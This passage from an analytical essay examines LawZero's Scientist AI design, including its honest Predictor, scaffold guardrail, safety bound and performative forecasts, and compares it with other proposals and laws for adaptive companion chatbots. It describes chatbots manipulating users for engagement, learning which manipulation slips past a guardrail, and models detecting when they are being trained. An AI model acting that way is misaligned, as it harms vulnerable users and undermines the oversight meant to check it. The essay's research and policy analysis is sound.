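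The Predictor is trained to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that might account for a record, and these must include whether the claim itself is true. A fact like the shape of the Earth can help explain thousands of statements by different people, so the Predictor should do better by inferring facts than by memorising what each person tends to say.

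If a user writes "I'm fine on my own", the data records only that they wrote it, so the Predictor can still give a low probability that they are fine. Its training gives it no incentive to agree with them, because it wasn't trained to continue conversations or please anyone.

The paper states what this sorting of records must achieve but gives no finished method. This gap is large because most of what people write about their own lives mixes fact, opinion and politeness.

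The Predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Training pushes the answer towards

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is a broad set of starting beliefs that favours simple theories, and $D_n$ is the fixed dataset of $n$ records. $P_n$, the Bayesian posterior, is what someone who started with those beliefs should believe after accounting for all the records. With more computing power the Predictor should get closer to $P_n$, but $P_n$ can be wrong where there is little data.

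The Predictor also keeps no state between queries. Its answer depends only on the current question and context, so it can't save information for later queries as part of a longer plan.

### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster can be accurate by making its own predictions come true. In LawZero's example, a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true could learn to do something similar if its forecasts affected events.

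Scientist AI uses consequence-invariant training, which bans rewarding or selecting a system for the effects of its outputs. The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the Predictor, and the choice between copies saved during training. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences. If the data support a 50 percent chance that a user will stay home, training can penalise the Predictor for answering 30 percent, but not for causing the user to stay home.

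*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a formal version. Suppose someone relabels possible futures, swapping only those that are equally likely under the starting beliefs. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts affect the odds of each step. A Predictor with the required symmetry can't use its forecasts to drive the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. But it could drive the number towards zero, which stays the same when left and right are swapped.

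The symmetry probably protects users less. Going out and staying in aren't symmetric, because they already differ in many ways in past data. The paper says the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but doesn't settle how many there are. For a companion app, then, the plain rule against rewarding consequences matters more than the formal symmetry.

### The scaffold and its guardrail

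The Predictor only returns probabilities. The ordinary program code around it, called the scaffold, selects the questions and controls what happens with the answers. Any agency the system needs is supposed to be in this code, which people can read.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing that number, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some harm on the designers' list would be if it gives the answer and if it doesn't. The Predictor estimates a 30 percent chance of harm from releasing the answer, so the scaffold withholds it.

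This comparison assumes that not answering is the cautious choice. That is often true for questions about toxins, but not answering a desperate person may also do harm, and the paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

The paper's main theorem is about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The theorem says that

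$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All the Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into bands, so that those in each band have about the same total error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the share of dangerous Predictors in the band where that share is highest. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the share across all bands.

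To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band. If training can increase that share up to a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could increase it up to a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. Rewarding a system for its effects could produce an increase that large, because training would then select for systems that cause those effects.

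The result depends on whether both numbers are small. The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The paper imagines a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for all of them to be severely harmed. If each error occurred in 1 percent of Predictors, independently of the others, the chance of a Predictor making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

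The paper presents this only as an illustration and doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for chatbots, because a Predictor that wrongly predicts that constant reassurance is good for lonely people could make the same mistake in all 10,000 replies. If the errors always occurred together, the chance would be 1 percent instead of $10^{-20000}$. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors might be much less rare if the errors that matter are of a common kind. A few mistaken ideas about what is good for people could be errors of this kind.

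The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, and the theorem assumes a limit on how much. Nobody can calculate $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar error, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

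The safety argument also assumes that the starting beliefs and the data were not chosen to steer events, and that the guardrail keeps total harm low when it uses the ideal probabilities $P_n$. Checking answers one at a time doesn't ensure that total harm stays low, since many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable effect.

The theorem covers only danger that arises inside the Predictor. It excludes mistakes caused by missing data, misuse, malicious queries, several Predictors interacting, and agents that people build from the Predictor and a scaffold. It also measures harm by $P_n$, so a danger that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

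### Adding a user

Suppose the planner's maker rebuilds it around the Predictor. The scaffold can describe the user in the context of each query: they moved to the city in March, asked for a push to go out, usually book for one, and wrote tonight that it has been an awful week. It can then request the probability that the user will be glad tomorrow if they go to the quiz night. The answer would be different for another user, but producing it would not change the Predictor.

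The planner can therefore make inferences about its users and use stored information about them without breaking any of the rules. The scaffold holds this memory and can add old notes to new queries. It could even query the Predictor about what the user would want after thinking it over, though the answer would depend on how well the Predictor had generalised from other evidence.

If the Predictor is rewarded when users accept its suggestions, training selects Predictors for their effects on people, which the design forbids. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states that its arguments do not cover training on the system's own interactions with feedback about their results.

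Keeping the Predictor free of such training doesn't stop the planner from manipulating users. The planner could generate ten possible replies, use the Predictor to estimate how long each would keep the user talking, and send the one with the highest estimate. Every estimate could be unbiased, because the goal of longer conversations would come from the planner.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. The critic concluded that the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. Bengio and colleagues had warned that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each step. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design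 is more compatible with agency than many people had understood, and said he could have explained this better.

The scaffold is supposed to choose by explicit, audited criteria. The paper's examples include predicted harm and calibration, which means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. But the list isn't exhaustive, and a company could openly write "longest expected conversation" into the code as a criterion. An auditor would at least find it there, unlike a target that a chatbot had learned from users' ratings.

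The Predictor also doesn't write replies. LawZero describes a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. In a companion app, the generator might well be an ordinary chatbot trained on users' approval. The guardrail would then block replies likely to cause a listed harm, but might pass thousands that each made the user slightly less interested in friends. If the company kept training the chatbot with the guardrail in place, the chatbot could learn which kinds of manipulation it fails to block. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering out harmful conversations sometimes taught a model subtler manipulation.

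### Two accurate forecasts

The design has more trouble with performative predictions, which change what they predict. Suppose an easily influenced user asks the planner how likely they are to go to a party on Saturday. Without a forecast, 50 percent of people like this user go. If the planner predicts 90 percent, they feel that they are the kind of person who goes, and 90 percent do. If it predicts 20 percent, only 20 percent go.

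Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose that after a forecast of 40 percent or more, attendance ends up halfway between the forecast and 90 percent, and after a lower one, halfway between the forecast and 20 percent. A forecast of 50 percent then leads 70 percent of users to go, and a forecast of 30 percent leads 25 percent to go. Only the forecasts of 90 and 20 percent match what happens after users hear them.

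The 2025 proposal was to have the AI make forecasts about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. The correct forecast for that world is 50 percent, but if a planner showed users that forecast, it would be off by 20 percentage points.

The 2026 paper instead treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. The scaffold looks for a number $q$ that stays correct after its release:

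$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

$Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, $\tilde{Q}$ is the forecast the user hears, and "do" means that the scaffold sets that forecast to $q$. For the party, the solutions are 0.9 and 0.2. For some users, no solution exists. A contrary user might go whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stay home otherwise. The scaffold then has to pick the forecast with the smallest error, which is 50 percent, even though it is off by 50 percentage points.

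Training could favour one of the two forecasts, 90 or 20 percent, if it scored them on what happened after release. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where going counts as 1 and staying home as 0. The expected penalty is 0.09 for the 90 percent forecast and 0.16 for the 20 percent forecast, so this training would favour sending people to parties. If discouraged users settled at 5 percent instead of 20, the expected penalty for a 5 percent forecast would be about 0.05, and training would favour keeping them at home. In both cases, it would favour the more predictable outcome. Consequence-invariant training prevents this by never scoring the Predictor on the effects of its released forecasts.

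Both forecasts are calibrated, so calibration can't determine which one to use. The paper leaves that choice to the scaffold's audited criteria. One permitted criterion is lower predicted harm, but then somebody has to decide what counts as harm.

Suppose the designers' list includes spending the evening alone. Without a forecast, half of these users do so, and a forecast of 20 percent raises the share to 80 percent. The guardrail measures the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, which here rises by 1.39. With a limit of 0.5, the scaffold would reject the 20 percent forecast and give the user the 90 percent forecast instead.

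Suppose they list drinking too much as the harm instead, and half the people who go to the party drink too much. The high forecast raises the share of users who do so from 25 to 45 percent, an increase of 0.90 in the log-odds. The scaffold would reject that forecast and show the user the 20 percent forecast instead. The Predictor is the same in both cases, and equally honest, but the listed harm determines which forecast the user sees and so affects whether the user goes to the party.

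This is a value judgement about the user's life, and the scaffold can't avoid it by staying silent. If it does, half of these users will go to the party, which may or may not be the best outcome. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a defender of the design argued that the truth determines such a system's answers, regardless of what people do with them. A footnote to that argument excludes self-fulfilling forecasts. This exception rarely matters for questions about physics, but it will often apply to a planner that talks to people about themselves.

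One reply is that the judgement can at least be inspected. An auditor can see that the scaffold favours forecasts that make loneliness less likely, ask who decided this, and test what would happen under another rule. The company could also let users choose the rule. None of this is possible when the rule is hidden in a network's parameters. LawZero claims only that the design produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", not that it produces good values.

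The reply is good, but the effects of an easily read criterion can still be hard to foresee. Less obvious parts of the code can also determine which forecast is published. Suppose the scaffold starts from a guess, predicts what would happen if that guess were published, and repeats the process with the prediction as the new guess. Starting at 50 percent, it moves to 70, 80 and 85, and settles at 90. Starting at 30 percent, it moves to 25 and settles at 20. An engineer who picks the starting guess for speed therefore also determines how many people go to the party, so the audit would have to cover that line of code too.

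Letting users choose the rule also works best before the planner has influenced them much. Someone who has spent a year hearing that they will probably stay home may well choose the rule that predicts staying home.

### The loop across versions

The design allows people's reactions to be used as data but not as a reward. After the planner has been in use for a year, the company may add records of that year to the dataset and train a new Predictor on all of it. The new records are treated like any others. One might show that the planner gave a certain user a figure of 90 percent and that the user went.

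There is a good reason to let the Predictor train on records of real users. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical LessWrong post, argues that learning what causes what requires either acting or making causal assumptions. The design does make causal assumptions, such as that a cause can't come after its effect, and its data can include experiments people have run. But the first Predictor would have few records of how people respond to its own forecasts. The paper suggests teaching it with small artificial cases. Records of real users would teach it far more and make the guardrail better at spotting harmful replies, but they would also make it easier for a badly designed scaffold to find persuasive replies.

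A slow loop can return in this way even if nobody rewards anything. Suppose the scaffold skips the search for a forecast that stays correct, and each version's forecast is just the share of similar users who went out the year before. Without a forecast, 50 percent went out, so the first version's forecast is 50 percent, and 70 percent then go. The second version's forecast is 70 percent, and 80 percent go. Over several versions the figure approaches 90 percent. If the first dataset had come from a cold winter in which only 30 percent went out, the same procedure would have ended near 20 percent. Every version describes the previous year correctly, and nobody has decided how these people should live.

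No step here searches for forecasts that change people, whereas training on acceptances in the ten-evening example favoured whatever suggestion people would come to accept. Under the causal test for agents, the loop also has no goal concerning attendance, because the forecasts would follow attendance just as closely if users never saw them. The loop can still change what users want, in a direction that depends on chance patterns in the early data.

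The search for a stable forecast removes this drift, since the scaffold would go straight to 90 or 20 percent by a stated rule. Slower drift could remain, because the guardrail compares giving each answer with giving none under current conditions. Suppose the limit allows each yearly version to raise the odds that a user becomes isolated by 10 percent, and each version does. Every new version starts with users who are already more isolated and may raise the odds by another 10 percent. After ten versions, the odds are about 2.6 times what they were, although every version passed its check. The theorem covers a single Predictor, and the paper leaves open how to track cumulative risk. A company could do so by comparing users with their situation before the first version, or with people who never used the planner.

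The loop becomes more dangerous if users' reactions also affect which Predictor the company keeps. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rules this out in its general description of the design, where the results of deployment must not influence the selection of future Predictors. Its formal requirement, however, applies within one training run, and people make many decisions between runs that aren't in the training code. A team might keep the settings behind last year's most popular version, or cancel a version that users disliked. Even choosing the version whose released forecasts turned out most accurate would favour Predictors that make people more predictable.

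Data can also be selected unintentionally. People who delete the planner stop producing records, so later datasets mostly describe the people it suited. The paper's mathematics includes variables that represent which observations get recorded, so an ideal Predictor could account for this selection. A real one would need some evidence about why the others left, but the company knows least about those people.

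To rule out the loop, an auditor would therefore have to examine the Predictor and also find out which records entered each dataset and why the company released one version and dropped another. The design makes this easier than for most chatbots, because each training run has a fixed dataset that the company can keep.

### Criticism and results so far

The critic with the chess example also doubted that fitting the data leaves a system no freedom. Several theories of the world might fit equally well, and a very capable system could choose the one whose answers had the effects it preferred. The 2026 paper partly answers this, because its ideal Predictor would spread its probability over all those theories instead of choosing one. A real Predictor only approximates the ideal, so the paper relies on the safety bound to show that the Predictor's errors are unlikely to form a dangerous pattern.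 The strength of the objection therefore depends on two numbers that nobody can yet measure.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. It might, but a person would still have to follow that advice, and the guardrail could block it if the designers had listed that danger. The post also argues that a system barred from exploring will always lag behind systems that explore. The design lets a scaffold run searches and experiments, so the Predictor still gets new evidence. It may learn more slowly, though, because it can't absorb the results until its next training run.

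*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. That seems the right way to read the theorem, because most of the harms to users described here would come from the scaffold, the list of harms or the company's choices between versions.

As of late November 2026, LawZero's list of research included no results from a trained Predictor. The most recent experiments listed used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often identify which sentence was affected. LawZero's researchers suggest that models might use such signals to detect that they are being trained. That would matter for safety tests, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether the Predictor works.

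Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. The paper also suggests an experiment that wouldn't require building a Predictor from scratch. Researchers could train an ordinary language model further by the new method and compare its safety and reasoning with the original's. They could include the party question to test whether the model recognises that both forecasts would come true.

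## Limits on adaptive systems in design and in law

Bengio's design restricts how developers train a system. Other proposals restrict what a system can do, how it behaves towards its users, or what companies may sell. A companion app is a hard case for most of them because it can do almost nothing in the outside world but may still strongly influence its user.

### Bounded services

Drexler would replace a single general-purpose mind with many services, each performing one kind of task. A translation service, for example, could become far better than any human translator and still only translate. Developers could also build agents, but only as one product among many. Drexler argues that optimising a system strongly for a bounded task tends to narrow it, so a very capable service need not have broad goals.

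Keeping a student company for an evening is also a task with limited time and resources. It ends when the student goes to bed, and it needs no money or access to other software. But these limits don't restrict how a year of such evenings affects the student. Drexler lists "seductive and addictive applications" among the risks of AI services, so he does not claim in his services model that every service is safe.

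Drexler's treatment of advice is more useful here. If developers optimise an adviser for results, it can gain by manipulating its clients, because the results depend on what they decide. The alternative is to score each option on the assumption that the client takes it. If $m$ is a message, $a$ is what the student does and $V(a)$ is how good that is for him, the two scores are

$$\sum_{a} P(a \mid m)\,V(a) \quad \text{and} \quad V(a)$$

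Suppose a quiz night is worth 8 to the student, a film at home is worth 5, and ignoring the advice is worth nothing. He follows a suggestion to go to the quiz 40 percent of the time and a suggestion to watch the film 90 percent of the time. Scoring by results gives the quiz 3.2 (0.4 × 8) and the film 4.5 (0.9 × 5), so the planner suggests the film. It could also raise the quiz's score to 6.4 by finding a message that persuades him to go 80 percent of the time. The second rule uses only the values of the activities, 8 and 5, so the quiz scores higher however the suggestion is worded.

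The second rule removes the reward for persuasion, unless the company restores it by keeping whichever version gets the most advice accepted. Drexler warns that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages" anyway. The rule is also hard to apply to a companion. An adviser's client makes a decision after hearing the advice, and the rule ignores how the client came to make it. The student's conversation with his companion is itself the service, so there is no later decision to hold fixed.

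### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AGI as combining high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre's "tool AI" can be extremely capable if it avoids that combination and people can control it to a degree that matches its capability.

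Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours from that liability, giving companies a financial reason to build tools.

The student's companion is general, since it will discuss football, his mother or his thesis, and it may be very good at conversation. But it only replies to his messages, in text, so its autonomy is low and it passes. It would still pass if it became better at conversation than any human. Caps on computing power wouldn't help much either. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model with only 8 billion parameters learned to single out vulnerable simulated users.

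A low-autonomy companion may well reduce the risks Aguirre has in mind, which are mainly loss of control, concentrated power and the replacement of human beings, but that doesn't show that it is safe for the student.

The companion arguably has more autonomy than it seems to if its automatic retraining counts as part of the system. Aguirre's three properties would then cover more systems, but only if assessors examined the process that updates the model as well as the model itself. A simpler fix is to treat adaptiveness as a fourth property with its own limits.

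### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has combined a limit on capability with rules of conduct. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a preference for systems that focus on particular problems and domains and aren't highly autonomous. On 14 September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models and opened a six-week consultation.

The draft contains versions of all three conditions for being a tool. *微软：人比AI更重要* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes two of them. The first, which resembles the goal condition, is that MAI models should not start goals of their own or extend a task beyond what the user or operator reasonably asked for. The second, which resembles the ends condition, is that they should help people reflect and develop their own goals without swaying their values or taking over their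 choices.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) sets out the rules that come closest to the action condition. Models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping point, and a model needs new authorisation to continue past it. If a model could finish a task only by seriously violating Microsoft's code, it must fail the task.

An auditor can test the stopping rule by running a model past its stopping point. Testing whether the model sways users' values is much harder. A planner that leads a shy user to love choir practice has helped the user develop a new goal, which the draft code calls for, but has arguably also changed the user's values, which the code discourages. The two instructions are compatible only with a way to tell good influence from bad, which the code was supposed to provide.

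Hennis explains that the code ranks above the policies of operators, the businesses that build products on the models, and that those policies rank above users' preferences. If the student asks his companion to stop chatting at eleven but the operator has instructed it to keep conversations going, the operator's instruction prevails unless the code protects the student's request. The rule on values might protect it, but only if another hour of chatting about football counts as swaying his values.

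The draft covers only MAI models, so it doesn't cover a companion that runs on another company's model, even if Microsoft hosts that model. Microsoft was not yet using the code in training when it published the draft, and planned a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. Hennis advises businesses to treat the code "as evidence, not as a control", which seems right. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with a published rule, but the rule doesn't restrict how a company chooses which version to release.

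### Judging the relationship

Rules of conduct usually apply to one reply at a time. An AI companion could send a student a kind and accurate reply every Friday for fifty weeks while he gradually stopped seeing his friends. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that developers should assess the relationship as well as the individual replies.

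*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* describes conventional alignment as a process in which developers specify or demonstrate the human goals a system should learn, then check whether it meets them. To keep this practical, researchers have assumed that the goals are stable, fixed in advance and formed outside the user's interaction with the system. The paper drops that assumption. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other.

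The idea is closer to the ends condition than a limit on autonomy is, because it concerns where the user's goals come from. It also explains why a user's satisfaction isn't enough evidence of success. But it identifies only what to assess, not what counts as a good result. Someone still has to decide whether a student who now prefers his companion to his old friends has lost something or has left a group he never liked.

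Assessing a relationship also takes information. The companion would need to keep track of the student's friends to find out whether it is replacing them, and the same record would help a company that wanted to keep him at home. A company could reduce this problem by having independent researchers survey a random sample of users every few months. It would then learn whether its users were becoming isolated without the companion needing extra information.

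Some developers prefer a simpler rule against attachment. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a LessWrong post, quotes an instruction that Claude should be careful not to let users become emotionally attached to or dependent on it. A commenter objected that this is a problem for people who have no other relationships, even if it suits the company. The objection is reasonable, because an abrupt refusal to be friendly could hurt an isolated person. A companion that helps that person meet other people might reduce dependence without taking away the companionship they have.

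Professional bodies are writing more detailed guidance. According to Emotional AI Lab, an IEEE standard for AI companions contains 29 recommended practices, which cover emotional dependency, manipulation and flattery designed to increase engagement. Companies that profit from flattery can ignore these recommendations unless a law or a customer requires them to comply.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, for "explicit or implicit objectives". The Act doesn't divide systems into tools and agents.

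Under the Act, a system therefore needs some autonomy to count as AI, but adaptiveness is optional, as the word "may" indicates. The recitals, which explain the Act's articles, describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A companion that retrains itself on one student's reactions clearly has this capacity. One that changes only when the company releases a new version trained on everyone's reactions arguably doesn't, although each version may influence users more than the last.

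Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads a person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

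Two features of the ban suit it to adaptive systems. First, it covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and under the recitals the provider need not have intended the harm. Second, the recitals include harm that accumulates over time. A company therefore can't escape the ban merely by showing that nobody planned the result and that each conversation did little damage.

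The ban would still be hard to apply to the student's case, since he knows that he is talking to an AI and that it is late. A regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique, show that it impaired his ability to decide, and connect it to significant harm. If he has come to want these conversations, he may say that he chose them freely every night. The ban is better suited to an app that invents an emergency when he tries to leave than to one he gradually comes to prefer to other company.

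The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. Article 5 bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. These rules could cover a headset that infers a user's mood from heart rate, but they do not cover a companion that infers loneliness from the words of the student's messages. The companion may be just as good at finding when he is least likely to log off.

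The Act addresses feedback only in its requirement that high-risk systems that continue to learn in use be designed to limit the risk of biased outputs affecting their later inputs. Most high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, so this rule would not normally cover an ordinary companion app. Extending a similar rule to companion apps would address the problem much more directly, since it would apply to the feedback loop between the system and its user.

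### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. The rule for minors matters because, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues note, reports suggest that as many as 70 percent of US teenagers use AI companions.

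New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for suicidal thoughts. It also requires that all users, including adults, be reminded every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. If the student lives in New York and talks from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m., he gets a reminder at midnight.

The definitions in these laws pick out different kinds of adaptation:

| Kind of adaptation | EU AI Act | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
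|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the user within a conversation | Counts as inference from input | "Adaptive" responses | Includes unprompted questions about emotions |
| Memory across conversations | No separate mention | Implied by a lasting relationship | Named directly |
| Training on one user's reactions | Counts as adaptiveness | No mention | No mention |
| Training on many users' reactions | Adaptiveness only if the system changes while in use | No mention | No mention |

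The two state laws define companions by behaviour that a user can notice, so covered products are fairly easy to recognise. The definitions do not depend on how the behaviour arose. A company has the same duties whether its companion has fixed parameters or the company retrains it every night to lengthen conversations.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging greater engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. It was the part most relevant to preference shifts because it addressed what companies want from users as well as what companies must disclose to them.

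Lawmakers also disagree about which products to regulate. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship. It attributes the risks to the underlying language models and to design features such as sycophancy. The planner, which began as a tool for planning routes, supports this view. A rule based on what a system does would continue to cover the planner as it changed, but one based on marketing would stop applying whenever the company described it as a map.

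### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tool AIs would be unstable even if tools were safer. One reason is that agents are more useful. Someone who asks for directions mainly wants to reach the destination, and a tool leaves the rest of the work to them.

Human review also slows a process down. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous speeds it up by a factor of at most $1/h$. A trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can become at most twice as fast while the overseer remains. As the machine gets faster, the human share of the delay grows, and so does the company's gain from removing the overseer. Human players once improved on chess programs by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen writes, such teams increasingly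 lost because of the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's second argument is that agency improves learning. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. An agent can also decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool on any task, given enough data to learn when action is unhelpful.

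The argument about learning is less worrying than it sounds. Many of the choices Branwen counts as agency happen inside the computer, such as which part of a text to process more carefully. By the causal test, a system can make all these choices without any goal that concerns its users. The argument about usefulness has proved stronger, since companies now deploy agents widely.

Both arguments extend to personalisation. A planner that already has information about its user saves them from having to explain what they want, and it learns faster by observing their responses. Suppose the student accepts 80 percent of jazz suggestions and 40 percent of pub quiz suggestions. Over 100 evenings, a planner that alternates between them gets about 60 acceptances. One that tries each five times and then keeps to the more successful gets about 78, if the trial picks jazz, so a company that refuses to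 let its planner learn from his reactions gives up about 18 acceptances.

The same procedure would go wrong in the ten-evenings example. Five suggestions to call a friend would get 3.0 acceptances on average, while five offers to talk to the planner would get 3.5, because the offers themselves make talking to it more appealing. A procedure used to detect that a user likes jazz can therefore also cause the user to like talking to the planner.

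YouTube has already taken a step of this kind by moving from predicting the next video someone would watch to reinforcement learning, which Branwen cites as a case of an agent replacing a tool. The trading firm in the earlier example profits by removing the slow human, but a companion app's maker may profit by keeping the human there for longer.

### What could resist the pressure

Karnofsky's defenders can reply that removing people from a process often saves very little time. If a manager takes an hour to approve a plan that software then carries out over 100 hours, removing the manager saves only about 1 percent of the time. Drexler similarly argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. This reply works for large, infrequent decisions, but not for the student, who makes hundreds of small choices in an evening and has nobody else reviewing them.

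A scaffold could do some of that reviewing. Scientist AI puts the acting part of a system in readable code, and an ordinary chatbot can also have a separate checker. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that a second AI agent that evaluates the conversation could help prevent one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. Such a checker would let a company keep a capable chatbot without relying on it to limit its own behavior. But the checker would have the same weakness as Scientist AI's guardrail if the company kept training the chatbot against it.

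Companies can also personalise by asking users what they like instead of learning from their reactions. The student can say that he likes jazz. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found a small gain from tuning models to individuals, which suggests that a company would lose little by giving up that kind of training. It would probably lose more by giving up training on the whole population's approval, the kind of adaptation that the state laws don't mention.

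Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Regulation has an advantage over voluntary restraint because it binds competitors too. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had ruled out offering erotic chatbots and added, "Other companies will build that." One company's refusal may therefore affect which company users choose more than which products they can get. Suleyman doesn't object to companionship in general. An earlier Fortune (2025) article quotes him describing his work at Microsoft as creating "lasting, sustained interaction with a companion".

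Restraint would be easier to sustain if users preferred it, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey favoured corrections or other viewpoints, but more than half of those who tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots chose the sycophantic one. What users seem to prefer may depend on when a company asks. At noon, the student might agree to pay for a companion that stops at eleven, but a company that measures demand by what he does at half past eleven will conclude that he doesn't want one.
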